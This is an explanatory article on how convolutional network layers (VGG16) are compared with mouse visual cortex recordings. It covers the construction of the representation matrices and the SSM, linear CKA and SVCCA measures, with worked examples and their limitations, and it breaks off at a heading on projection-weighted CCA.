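# Comparing convolutional network layers with visual cortex using SSM and SVCCA

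## The recordings, the networks and the representation matrix

Neuroscientists compare areas of an animal's visual cortex with convolutional neural networks, which are computer models that learn to classify images, to find out how each area represents what the animal sees. An experimenter records how neurons in an area respond to a set of images, runs the same images through the network, and checks which of the network's layers the area most resembles. Early layers respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and later layers to more complex combinations, so the position of the best-matching layer roughly indicates how complex the area's representation is. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, called a network used this way a "yardstick". They compared six visual areas of the mouse with a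 network named VGG16.

### Convolutional networks and VGG16

A convolutional network passes an image through a fixed sequence of layers. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes the values in a small window of the layer below, multiplies them by a set of weights called a filter, and adds up the products. A further step sets negative sums to zero. The layer applies the same filter at every position, so a single filter produces a whole map of responses, called a channel, that marks where in the image its feature occurs. Shi (2022), in *Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, writes the operation as

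$$A_{l+1}(a,b,j)=\sum_i\sum_x\sum_y A_l(as+x,\;bs+y,\;i)\,F(x,y,i,j)$$

where $A_l$ is the activity of layer $l$, $a$ and $b$ give the position in the map, $i$ and $j$ index the input and output channels, $F$ is the filter and $s$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step.

Pooling layers shrink the maps. VGG16's max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the map's width and height. Convolution and pooling both enlarge a unit's receptive field, the patch of the original image that can influence the unit. Two stacked 3×3 convolutions cover a 5×5 patch, and three cover 7×7. After each pooling layer, each convolution widens the patch by twice as many pixels as before.

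VGG16 comes from the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built a series of networks that differed only in depth. VGG16 is the version with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. It has about 138 million weights. They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The training used no brain data, so any resemblance to cortex comes from the architecture, the photographs and the classification task.

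Shi and colleagues number the layers from 0, the input image, to 18, the last pooling layer. They leave out the fully connected layers, which in their standard form accept only maps of the size that a 224×224 image produces. The table gives the size of each layer for the 64×64 images used in the mouse comparison. The unit counts and receptive fields are calculated from the published architecture.

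| Layer | Type | Map size | Channels | Units | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Input | 64×64 | 3 | 12,288 | 1 |
| 1–2 | Convolution | 64×64 | 64 | 262,144 each | 3, 5 |
| 3 | Max-pooling | 32×32 | 64 | 65,536 | 6 |
| 4–5 | Convolution | 32×32 | 128 | 131,072 each | 10, 14 |
| 6 | Max-pooling | 16×16 | 128 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 7–9 | Convolution | 16×16 | 256 | 65,536 each | 24, 32, 40 |
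| 10 | Max-pooling | 8×8 | 256 | 16,384 | 44 |
| 11–13 | Convolution | 8×8 | 512 | 32,768 each | 60, 76, 92 |
| 14 | Max-pooling | 4×4 | 512 | 8,192 | 100 |
| 15–17 | Convolution | 4×4 | 512 | 8,192 each | 132, 164, 196 |
| 18 | Max-pooling | 2×2 | 512 | 2,048 | 212 |

From layer 12 onward, the receptive field is nominally wider than the whole image. Before that, deeper layers have wider receptive fields and also come after more stages of processing, so a match between a cortical area and a middle layer could reflect either.

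### Visual areas in the macaque and the mouse

In primates, signals from the retina reach the primary visual area, V1, through the thalamus. V1 projects to V2, and V2 to many further areas. The review *Thalamocortical circuits for the formation of hierarchical pathways* counts more than 30 visual areas in primates and describes a dorsal pathway for motion and a ventral pathway for object recognition, with representations growing more complex along each. In macaques, the ventral pathway runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). Comparisons with networks usually take V1, V4 and IT as its early, middle and late stages. Anatomical and physiological evidence supports this order. Anatomists can tell forward from feedback connections by the cortical layers in which they start and end. From V1 to IT, receptive fields grow, responses begin later, and the stimuli that drive neurons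 best change from edges to whole objects.

The mouse has no such obvious chain. Its V1 borders many higher visual areas at once, nine by the current classification that *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* reports. Only one of them, the lateromedial area, meets V1 along the vertical midline of the visual field as V2 does in primates, which makes it the likely counterpart of V2. The recordings that Shi and colleagues used cover six areas, and the literature has two sets of names for them:

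- VISp, the primary area, also called V1
- VISl, lateral, also called LM
- VISal, anterolateral, or AL
- VISpm, posteromedial, or PM
- VISam, anteromedial, or AM
- VISrl, rostrolateral, or RL

Researchers disagree about how far these areas form a sequence. Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, argue from electrical recordings that they do. Anatomical work also supports some ordering. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* set V1 at level 0 and estimated every other area's level from the layers in which connections between areas end. Differences between the estimated levels had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured connection patterns. But a model of this kind assigns levels even when the steps between them are small. Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022), in *MouseNet*, built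 a network based on the anatomy of the mouse brain and used only three levels: VISp at the bottom, five lateral areas side by side in the middle, and a postrhinal area (VISpor) at the top.

Behavioural experiments further complicate the order proposed by electrophysiologists, which starts at LM and ends with PM and AM. *Performance in even a simple perceptual task* reports that suppressing activity at medial sites only weakly affected how well mice detected changes in contrast, and argues that PM is not downstream of V1 and the lateral areas, at least in that task. The borders between areas are also unsettled. *Topographic correspondence between retinotopic and whisker somatosensory map* divides RL into two subregions, only one of which contains a map of the whiskers, and *Mesoscale functional architecture in medial posterior parietal cortex* notes that studies have drawn RL and the neighbouring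 area A inconsistently.

If a comparison placed IT before V1 in the macaque, that result would count against the method. Researchers have no agreed order to check against in the mouse, and they use the network to help find one.

### The Allen Brain Observatory

The mouse recordings come from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public survey by the Allen Institute in Seattle. The institute planned the survey without a specific hypothesis so that other laboratories could use it in many ways. According to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023), the first release came in July 2016 and three more followed. In 2019, Shi and colleagues analysed a version with recordings from nearly 60,000 neurons in 243 adult mice, covering six visual areas, four cortical layers and twelve transgenic lines. The imaging dataset later grew to more than 63,000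 neurons and fourteen lines.

The institute recorded these neurons by two-photon calcium imaging. The mice carry a gene for GCaMP6f, a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active neuron, and a laser microscope films the glow through a window in the skull. Each transgenic line restricts the protein to certain kinds of cell. One field of view contains between a dozen and about 400 neurons, and the survey averages about 250 per animal, so no single mouse provides the thousands of neurons per area needed for a comparison with a network.

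The fluorescence trace is a slow and indirect record of electrical activity. The analysts first express the signal as a change relative to the neuron's baseline brightness, then use deconvolution to estimate when activity most likely occurred. This method assumes that each event adds a calcium response of fixed shape and that overlapping responses sum. It includes a penalty for each event, which favors fitting the trace with few events. The output is a list of event times and sizes. Each event is an estimate of a burst of activity and need not correspond to a single spike. The institute also ran a second survey of the same six areas with Neuropixels probes, which detect spikes directly. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* compares the two datasets, whose mice saw the same gratings, natural scenes and movie.

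During imaging, the mice were awake and head-fixed on a disc that they could turn by running, and they had no task. They saw gratings, noise patterns, movies and 118 natural images, which the institute had drawn from three photographic databases. Each natural image stayed on the screen for 250 milliseconds, with no grey screen before the next. Shi and colleagues note in describing the data for MouseNet that each image appeared 50 times. The 5,900 presentations took just under 25 minutes of the more than three hours of imaging per experiment. The number of distinct images was small because time was also needed for the other stimuli and the repeats.

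### Building the representation matrix

To compare these recordings with a network, researchers convert both into representation matrices, which are tables of responses with one row per image and one column per neuron or network unit. The mouse matrix has 118 rows. Shi and colleagues build the cortical matrix in three steps, each of which discards some information.

The first step is to average a neuron's event activity over the first 500 milliseconds after an image appears. This discards timing, so a neuron that fires early and briefly can have the same entry as one that fires late and weakly. The window is twice as long as the image was on the screen, which allows for the delay before cortex responds but also includes part of the response to the next image. The effect of this overlap mostly averages out over the repeats if the order of images changes from one pass to the next, but not if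 the order is fixed.

Next they average over the repeats. If $r_{ijt}$ is the response of neuron $j$ to image $i$ on trial $t$, the entry in the matrix is

$$R_{ij}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{ijt}$$

with $T=50$. When the trial-to-trial fluctuations are independent, averaging 50 trials cuts their standard deviation by a factor of about seven. This suits a comparison with VGG16, which gives the same output every time it receives the same image. But the animal never sees an average. It has to act on single presentations, and a neuron that responds strongly on ten trials and not at all on forty gets the same entry as one that responds weakly every time. The largest class of neurons in the survey did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and the matrix gives each of them a column like any other. Shi and colleagues tested how much this variability mattered by repeatedly resampling the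 trials before averaging, and their main conclusions held.

Averaging also combines trials recorded while the animal was in different states. Running and alertness change how strongly visual neurons respond, and de Vries and colleagues stress that activity in awake animals can shift greatly from moment to moment even when the animal seems quiet. If a mouse ran during more presentations of one image than of another, part of the difference between the two images' rows comes from the running. The survey includes running speed and pupil measurements, so an analyst could separate the trials by state before averaging.

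The last step places the columns from every mouse side by side and treats them as a single population for the area. Pooling gives each area thousands of neurons, but they come from different brains. Neurons in the same animal share fluctuations, so many of them may respond above their average on the same trial. Averaging has already removed these shared fluctuations from the matrix, and the raw data can't reveal any between neurons in different mice, because those neurons weren't recorded at the same time. The matrix still captures how similar the neurons' average responses are across the 118 images. The mixture of cell types in the pooled population depends on which transgenic lines the institute imaged in each area, and it may differ from the mixture in cortex.

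The network's matrix is simpler to make. Shi and colleagues resize the 118 images to 64×64 pixels, feed them to VGG16 and collect every activation in a layer. Each image produces a stack of maps, which they flatten into one row, with 262,144 entries in layer 1 and 2,048 in layer 18. Flattening keeps every value but drops the information about each unit's channel and position.

The resizing is meant to discard fine detail, because mice see poorly. In the MouseNet paper, Shi and colleagues take 0.5 cycles per degree as the upper limit of mouse acuity, which requires about one pixel per degree. The mouse's V1 covers roughly 60 degrees of the visual field vertically and 90 horizontally, which they simplify to an input of 64 by 64 pixels. VGG16 therefore receives smaller and coarser images than those it was trained on. Shi and colleagues left open whether a network retrained on low-resolution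 images would give the same results.

### Why a population-level measure is needed

Each row stands for the same photograph in both matrices, but the columns do not correspond. A sample of 2,000 neurons cannot be matched one-to-one with 262,144 units, and even with equal numbers, nothing would determine which neuron corresponds to which unit. The same problem arises between two mice, and between two copies of VGG16 trained from different random weights.

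A deeper obstacle than counting units is that two systems can divide the same information among their units differently. Suppose one system has a unit that signals the brightness of the left half of an image, $x$, and another that signals the brightness of the right half, $y$. A second system might have one unit for $x+y$ and another for $x-y$. Both systems carry exactly the same information, but no unit in the first behaves like any unit in the second, so a useful measure has to compare whole populations. Shi and colleagues chose two such measures. Similarity of similarity matrices (SSM) compares which images evoke similar responses in each population. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) searches for combinations of columns in one matrix that rise and fall with combinations of columns in the other.

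The first of these ideas is the older one in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008 to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models without matching their individual elements. In 2014, Yamins, Hong and colleagues, Cadieu and colleagues, and Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte made the first comparisons of deep networks with visual cortex. Yamins and his colleagues avoided the pairing problem differently, by predicting each macaque neuron's response from a weighted sum of the responses of a layer's units. They found that an intermediate layer best predicted V4 and the top layer best predicted IT. In 2015, Güçlü and van Gerven reported a similar progression in human brain scans, with deeper layers matching areas further along the ventral pathway. All of this work was on primates, in which the order of visual areas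 was already known.

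## Similarity of similarity matrices (SSM)

SSM measures the extent to which two systems represent the same pairs of images as similar. If images of a beach and a desert evoke similar responses in a cortical area, but images of a beach and a face evoke different ones, a matching network layer should show the same pattern. The method compares responses to pairs of images within each system, then compares the two resulting similarity matrices.

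### The algorithm

Shi and colleagues start with one representation matrix and calculate the Pearson correlation between every pair of its rows. Each row holds a whole population's responses to one image, so the correlation is high when the neurons that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. For images $i$ and $k$ and a population of $m$ neurons, it is

$$S_{ik}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_{ij}-\bar R_i)(R_{kj}-\bar R_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_{ij}-\bar R_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}(R_{kj}-\bar R_k)^2}}$$

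where $\bar R_i$ is the average response to image $i$ across all the neurons. With $n$ images, these correlations fill an $n\times n$ similarity matrix.

After doing the same for the other system, they flatten each matrix into a list of numbers and calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is the Pearson correlation of the numbers' ranks within each list. The result, SSM, is 1 when the image pairs have the same order in both systems, near 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

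The 118 images of the Allen Brain Observatory give a matrix with 13,924 entries. The matrix is symmetric, and every image has a correlation of 1 with itself, which leaves 118 × 117 / 2 = 6,903 distinct pairs. Each image belongs to 117 of these pairs, so their similarities are not independent measurements and the usual significance test for a rank correlation does not apply. Researchers instead estimate the correlation expected by chance by shuffling the images.

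The formula sums over neurons, so the size of the matrix doesn't depend on how many there are. The MouseNet paper by Shi and colleagues lists 14,173 recorded neurons for VISp and 2,040 for VISam, and layer 1 of VGG16 has 262,144 units, but all three produce a 118×118 matrix. The rows and columns stand for the same photographs in every system, so the entries already correspond. Researchers therefore don't need to find a mapping from neurons to units, which generally takes a separate set of data, according to *Representational geometry*. A small population still lowers the score, because correlations across few neurons are noisy.

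### A worked example

Suppose two systems respond to four images. The table gives the similarity of each of the six image pairs and its rank, where 1 is the least similar.

| Image pair | Similarity in A | Similarity in B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
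| 2 and 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 5 | 6 | −1 |

When no values tie, Spearman's coefficient for $N$ pairs with rank differences $d$ is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{6\times 35}\approx 0.83$$

In both systems, images 1 and 2 are similar, and so are images 3 and 4. The two systems' rankings of image pairs by similarity differ only by three swaps between neighbouring pairs.

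Flattening the whole 4×4 matrices raises the score to 0.93. Counting each pair twice has almost no effect. The increase comes from the four 1s on the diagonal, which take the highest ranks in both lists and so match perfectly for any two systems. Even if the six off-diagonal similarities had no rank correlation, the diagonal alone would produce a score of 0.58.

When the number of images $n$ is large, including the diagonal raises a score of $s$ by about $3(1-s)/n$. At 118 images, that adds about 0.025 to a true score of zero and about 0.013 to a score of 0.5. Lower scores rise slightly more, but the order of the scores never changes, so the same layer still scores highest. The increase matters when someone compares a low score with zero or with a score from another laboratory.

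Researchers commonly leave out the diagonal. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define RSA on one triangle of the matrix, and *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* uses only the values above the diagonal. Shi and colleagues write that they "flatten the matrices to vectors" but do not specify whether they dropped the diagonal, and neither the MouseNet paper nor Shi's thesis clarifies this. Anyone reproducing the scores would need to check how the public MouseNet code handles the diagonal. They would also need to check the response window, since the MouseNet paper averages activity over 250 milliseconds and the 2019 paper over 500.

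### What SSM ignores

Because Spearman's coefficient uses only ranks, SSM does not change when a transformation alters the similarities but keeps their order. Squaring every similarity in system B turns 0.6 into 0.36 and 0.1 into 0.01, and the score remains 0.83. For the same reason, SSM does not detect some large differences. In one population, all the similarities might lie between 0.90 and 0.95, so that every image evokes nearly the same pattern. In another, they might range from 0 to 0.9. If the order of the pairs is the same in both, SSM is 1.

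The Pearson correlation does not depend on the overall strength of the response to each image. Doubling every neuron's response to one image, or adding the same amount to every response, does not change that image's correlations with the others. This offers some protection against changes in the animal's state, such as if running multiplied every neuron's response to an image by the same factor. It also means that SSM does not measure whether two systems respond strongly to the same images.

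SSM is only approximately unaffected by rotation, which replaces the neurons with mixtures of them while preserving all lengths and angles between response patterns. For example, if three neurons respond with (1, 0, 0) to one image and (0, 1, 0) to another, the Pearson correlation between the two response patterns is −0.5. Replacing the first two neurons with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, keeps the patterns at right angles but changes the correlation to 0. This happens because Pearson's formula subtracts the average across neurons, which a rotation can change.

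Such a change affects SSM only if it changes the ranking of image pairs by similarity. If the average accounts for the same share of the response to every image, a rotation that removes it raises all the similarities but preserves their order. Real images differ somewhat in this share, so the ranking of some pairs may change. Reordering the neurons is a special case that doesn't change the average, so it has no effect on SSM.

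### What SSM does not ignore

Rescaling individual neurons' responses can change the score considerably. A neuron whose responses are ten times larger than the others' can contribute a hundred times as much to the sums in Pearson's formula, so a few very active neurons may determine most of the similarity matrix. This complicates the use of calcium imaging data because the size of an estimated event is relative to the neuron's own baseline brightness, so two neurons with the same spiking could have columns on different scales.

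Each neuron's mean response also affects the correlation between images. Consider four neurons that respond (1, 0, 1, 0) to one image and (0, 1, 0, 1) to another, which gives a correlation of −1. If the first neuron fires 10 units more to every image, the patterns become (11, 0, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 0, 1), and the correlation rises to 0.98. The extra activity carries no information about which image the animal saw. Across many images, it can also change how image pairs rank by similarity, because a constant background makes up more of the pattern when the rest of the response is weak.

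The example shows that translation, which adds the same vector to every row, leaves Pearson correlation unchanged only when the vector adds an equal amount to every neuron. Klabunde and colleagues, however, list Pearson correlation among the similarity functions that translation does not affect.

One remedy is to standardise each column before correlating the rows, by subtracting the neuron's mean across images and dividing by its standard deviation. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* does this for both brain scans and network units. Shi and colleagues do not describe such a step. But many neurons in the mouse data do not respond reliably to anything, and standardising would give the noise in their columns the same weight as the signal in the columns of responsive neurons.

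### Dissimilarities and other correlations

SSM is RSA under another name, and close to its original form. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini also used Pearson correlation within each system and Spearman correlation between systems, according to Klabunde and colleagues. Most RSA studies use dissimilarities, usually one minus the Pearson correlation. The subtraction reverses the order of the pairs in both systems, so the final score is the same.

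Replacing the correlation with Euclidean distance removes the effect of a neuron's constant background activity, because the distance between two response patterns depends only on how much each neuron's response changes from one image to the other. In the example with four neurons, the distance is 2 both before and after the first neuron's activity increases. Rotation does not affect distances either. But distances grow with the strength of the responses, an effect that Pearson correlation removes, and they still depend on the scale of individual neurons.

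Other variants replace the Spearman correlation in the last step with Pearson. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* prefers Spearman because it is "scale invariant", but multiplying all the similarities by a constant does not affect Pearson correlation either. *Computational neural dynamics of goal-directed visual attention in macaques* gives the better reason that Spearman does not assume a linear relationship between the two sets of values.

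In the worked example, Pearson correlation gives 0.91, while Spearman gives 0.83. Two of the six pairs are far more similar than the rest in both systems, and Pearson gives those large gaps more weight. Spearman counts each step in rank equally, whether the similarities differ by 0.5 or 0.001. In a set of 118 varied photographs, many pairs may have nearly equal similarities, so noise can determine much of their order.

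The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation may make little practical difference. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain responses to scenes with vision and language models, then repeated the analysis with Spearman in place of Pearson. Across brain regions, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. This suggests that the choice had little effect on which regions scored higher than others, though the scores themselves could still have differed.

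### Linear CKA

Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) also begins with similarities between images, but measures them with dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representation matrices after subtracting each column's mean, so that every neuron and every unit averages zero across the images. Then

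$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator appears to compare neurons with units, because each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is the dot product of one column from each system. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity to connect it with RSA:

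$$\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,k}(XX^{\mathsf T})_{ik}\,(YY^{\mathsf T})_{ik}$$

The matrices on the right have one row and one column per image, and each entry is the dot product of the responses to two images. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between these two similarity matrices, with each treated as a vector. It ranges from 0 to 1. Statisticians already knew it as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976.

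RSA gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if it uses squared Euclidean distances, subtracts the row and column means from each distance matrix, and takes the cosine between the resulting matrices. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) uses this kind of equivalence to apply its CKA results to centred RSA.

SSM subtracts each image's mean across neurons, whereas linear CKA subtracts each neuron's mean across images. Unlike SSM, linear CKA is exactly invariant to rotation. It also uses the actual sizes of the similarities and does not correct for the strength of the response to each image, so images that evoke unusual, strong responses count for more. The diagonal of its similarity matrix, unlike SSM's, measures how far the response to each image lies from the average response.

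Both measures are affected by changes to individual neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that scaling or duplicating units changes how much they contribute to linear CKA. The score for a pooled mouse population can therefore depend on which cell types the institute recorded most often.

Linear CKA also gives more weight to directions with high variance. A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons, and it produces a pattern of values across the images. Let $\mathbf p_i$ be the $i$-th such pattern in $X$, scaled to length 1, and $a_i$ the amount of variance it accounts for. For $Y$, call the patterns $\mathbf q_k$ and their variances $b_k$. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula as

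$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} a_i\,b_k\,(\mathbf p_i\cdot\mathbf q_k)^2}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)\left(\sum_k b_k^2\right)}}$$

The squared term measures how well two patterns match, and the product of their variances weights that match. Suppose each system has two patterns, with variances of 9 and 1. Linear CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, if the systems share only the large pattern, and 1/82, or about 0.01, if they share only the small one.

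Kornblith and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that networks trained from different random weights develop similar large patterns. A measure that weighted all directions equally would give 0.5 in both of the two-pattern cases above. In the scene study, linear CKA and RSA scores had a correlation of 0.91 across regions, but CKA gave relatively higher scores to lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a later visual region, and relatively lower scores to early visual areas.

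## SVCCA and its variants

SVCCA measures how closely weighted sums of cortical neurons can match weighted sums of network units. It works with the columns of the two representation matrices, whereas SSM starts from their rows.

### Canonical correlation analysis

The core of the method is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. For each image, CCA computes a weighted sum of the neurons' responses and a weighted sum of the units' responses. It chooses the weights that make the two sums correlate as highly as possible across images. It then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own system. It continues until the smaller system has no independent sums left.

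In the earlier example, one system has units for $x$ and $y$ and the other has units for $x+y$ and $x-y$. Adding the second system's units gives $2x$ and subtracting them gives $2y$. CCA finds weighted sums like these and returns two correlations of 1.

With $X$ and $Y$ centred as for linear CKA, the $i$-th canonical correlation is

$$\rho_i=\max_{\mathbf w_i,\,\mathbf v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf w_i,\;Y\mathbf v_i)$$

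where $X\mathbf w_i$ must be at right angles to every earlier $X\mathbf w_j$, and $Y\mathbf v_i$ to every earlier $Y\mathbf v_j$.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) solves this directly. It breaks $X$ into patterns across the images, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and gives each pattern a size, called its singular value. These are the patterns $\mathbf p_i$ from the formula for linear CKA. Let $P$ be the matrix with these patterns as columns, and $Q$ the matrix with the patterns $\mathbf q_k$ of $Y$. Any weighted sum of neurons, scaled to length 1, equals $P\mathbf a$ for some vector $\mathbf a$ of length 1, and any weighted sum of units equals $Q\mathbf b$. Their correlation is

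$$\mathrm{corr}(P\mathbf a,\;Q\mathbf b)=\mathbf a^{\mathsf T}(P^{\mathsf T}Q)\,\mathbf b$$

The maximum of this expression, the first canonical correlation, is the largest singular value of $P^{\mathsf T}Q$. The second canonical correlation is the second largest singular value, and so on. An analyst therefore needs one SVD for each system and a third for $P^{\mathsf T}Q$, the table of dot products between their patterns.

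The sizes of the patterns do not appear in $P^{\mathsf T}Q$, so a faint pattern counts as much as a strong one. CCA therefore gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation of the neurons, meaning any remixing or rescaling that another remixing could undo. A good reason to ignore such changes in a network layer is that the weights of a fully connected layer above can reverse them, leaving the network's output the same.

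### SVCCA as published

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used CCA to compare layers of neural networks, but reduced each layer first. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Apply SVD to each representation and keep the largest directions that together explain 99% of its variance.
2. Apply CCA to the two reduced representations.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

If the smaller reduced representation has $r$ directions, the score is

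$$\mathrm{SVCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$$

The paper is inconsistent about the 99% rule. Its main text refers to variance, which is proportional to the square of a singular value, but its appendix adds up the singular values themselves. With singular values of 10 and 0.5, the larger pattern accounts for 99.75% of the variance but only 95% of the sum, so the main text's rule would drop the smaller pattern and the appendix's would keep it. Anyone reproducing a published score needs to know which version the code used.

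Raghu and colleagues justify the SVD step with an example. Representation A has 50 directions. B has the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and C has the same 50 plus 150 other useful directions. CCA gives the same correlations for A with B as for A with C, although A captures everything useful in B and only part of C. If the noise has low variance, the SVD step removes it, leaving B with 50 directions and C with 200. But SVCCA averages the correlations over only A's 50 directions, so the score is 1 in both cases and doesn't reflect the different number of directions kept.

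They also found that a trained network can classify almost as accurately using only a few directions in a layer's activation space. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, the 25 directions that matched best between two trained copies of the network gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer.

### The dimension theorem

Ignoring every invertible linear transformation is a serious drawback when there are few images. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that does this gives the same score to all representations with at least as many neurons as images, provided that the responses to the images are linearly independent (no image's row of responses is a weighted sum of the others').

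For example, suppose there are three images and three neurons, and each neuron responds to a different image. The neurons' response patterns across the images are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The pattern (5, 2, 7) is five times the first pattern plus twice the second plus seven times the third. Any other pattern can be made the same way, so weighted sums of these neurons can reproduce any other system's responses to the three images.

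The general proof works in the same way. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two matrices with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, where $p\ge n$ and the rows of each are independent. Add $p-n$ further independent rows to each, which gives square, invertible matrices $X'$ and $Y'$. Now define $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$. The first $n$ rows of that equation are

$$XA=Y$$

So an invertible transformation turns $X$ into $Y$. If a measure $s$ ignores such transformations, then for any third representation $Z$,

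$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

The theorem applies to the mouse comparison, which has 118 images and at least 2,000 neurons or units in every cortical area and every layer of VGG16. Subtracting each column's mean removes one dimension, which leaves 117 independent patterns across the images. Both the neurons and the units can produce all 117, so plain CCA returns 117 correlations of 1. It would give the same result for VISp and layer 1, for VISp and layer 15, and for random numbers and either layer. No layer would match better than another, even with more recorded neurons.

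### Keeping 40 directions

Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the 40 directions with the largest variance from each representation and averaging the 40 canonical correlations. Forty directions can't produce every pattern across 118 images, so the correlations can now differ between layers.

The 99% rule would have been risky here because noise in the recordings spreads variance over many directions, so the rule could keep most of the 117. It would also keep a different number for each layer. According to *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, correlations tend to rise with the number of variables, so results from sets of different sizes are not comparable. Keeping 40 directions for every layer removes that difference, though they may account for most of the variance in one layer and much less in another.

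The analyst still has to choose the number, which *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) calls a "user-defined hyperparameter". Shi and colleagues do not report results for any other number, but some of the effects of changing it follow from the mathematics.

Keeping too many directions in SVCCA forces some correlations to equal 1, whatever the data. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (Song, Schreier and colleagues, 2016) shows that when the numbers of directions kept from the two representations add up to more than the number of samples, the excess is the number of correlations that must equal 1. The reason is geometric. For example, two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space must share at least a line, because 2 + 2 is one more than 3. With 117 dimensions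 available, an analyst can keep up to 58 directions per representation without forcing any correlation to equal 1.

| Directions kept | Images per direction | Correlations that must equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 | 0 of 20 |
| 40 | 3.0 | 0 of 40 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 43 of 80 |

With 80 directions, these 43 correlations alone would guarantee a score of at least 0.54 for every area and every layer. Forty directions is below the limit, but the method's developers recommend a wider margin. *Introduction*, a tutorial in Google's public code for the method, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), advises having five to ten times as many data points as neurons in the CCA step. That would mean 200 to 400 images for 40 directions, or only about 12 to 24 directions for 118 images. With too many directions, CCA can find weights that happen to align noise. For unrelated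 populations, the average squared correlation rises from about 0.17 with 20 directions to 0.34 with 40 and 0.68 with 80.

Keeping fewer directions can discard shared signals, because the directions with the most variance within one system are not always the ones it shares with the other. Song and colleagues simulated two data sets with 20 variables and 30 samples. The sets shared three signals, but each also contained two stronger signals that the other lacked. Keeping five directions worked best, since that was just enough to include all three shared signals. The estimated correlations were too low with fewer directions and too high with more. In the mouse, variation that has little to do with the images, such as the effects of running, could take up some of the leading directions and push a shared visual pattern down to thirtieth place, where an analysis with 20 directions would miss it.

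Song and colleagues also prove that keeping more directions never lowers any individual canonical correlation. The average can still fall because it includes more weak correlations. Suppose a layer and a cortical area share ten strong patterns and nothing else. Ignoring chance correlations, the average is 0.5 with 20 directions and 0.25 with 40. This drop may be larger for one layer than for another, so changing the number of directions could change which layer matches best.

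Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways*, kept 40 directions both for mouse data with 118 images and for two macaque data sets with 2,100 and 3,200 images. They argue that this reduction brings the number of network features closer to the number of recorded neurons and selects the most important features. Forty directions are about a third of the available dimensions with 118 images, but only about 1% with 3,200. Chance alignment therefore raises the mouse scores much more than the macaque scores, so a higher SVCCA score for the mouse does not necessarily mean a closer match.

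### Projection-weighted CCA

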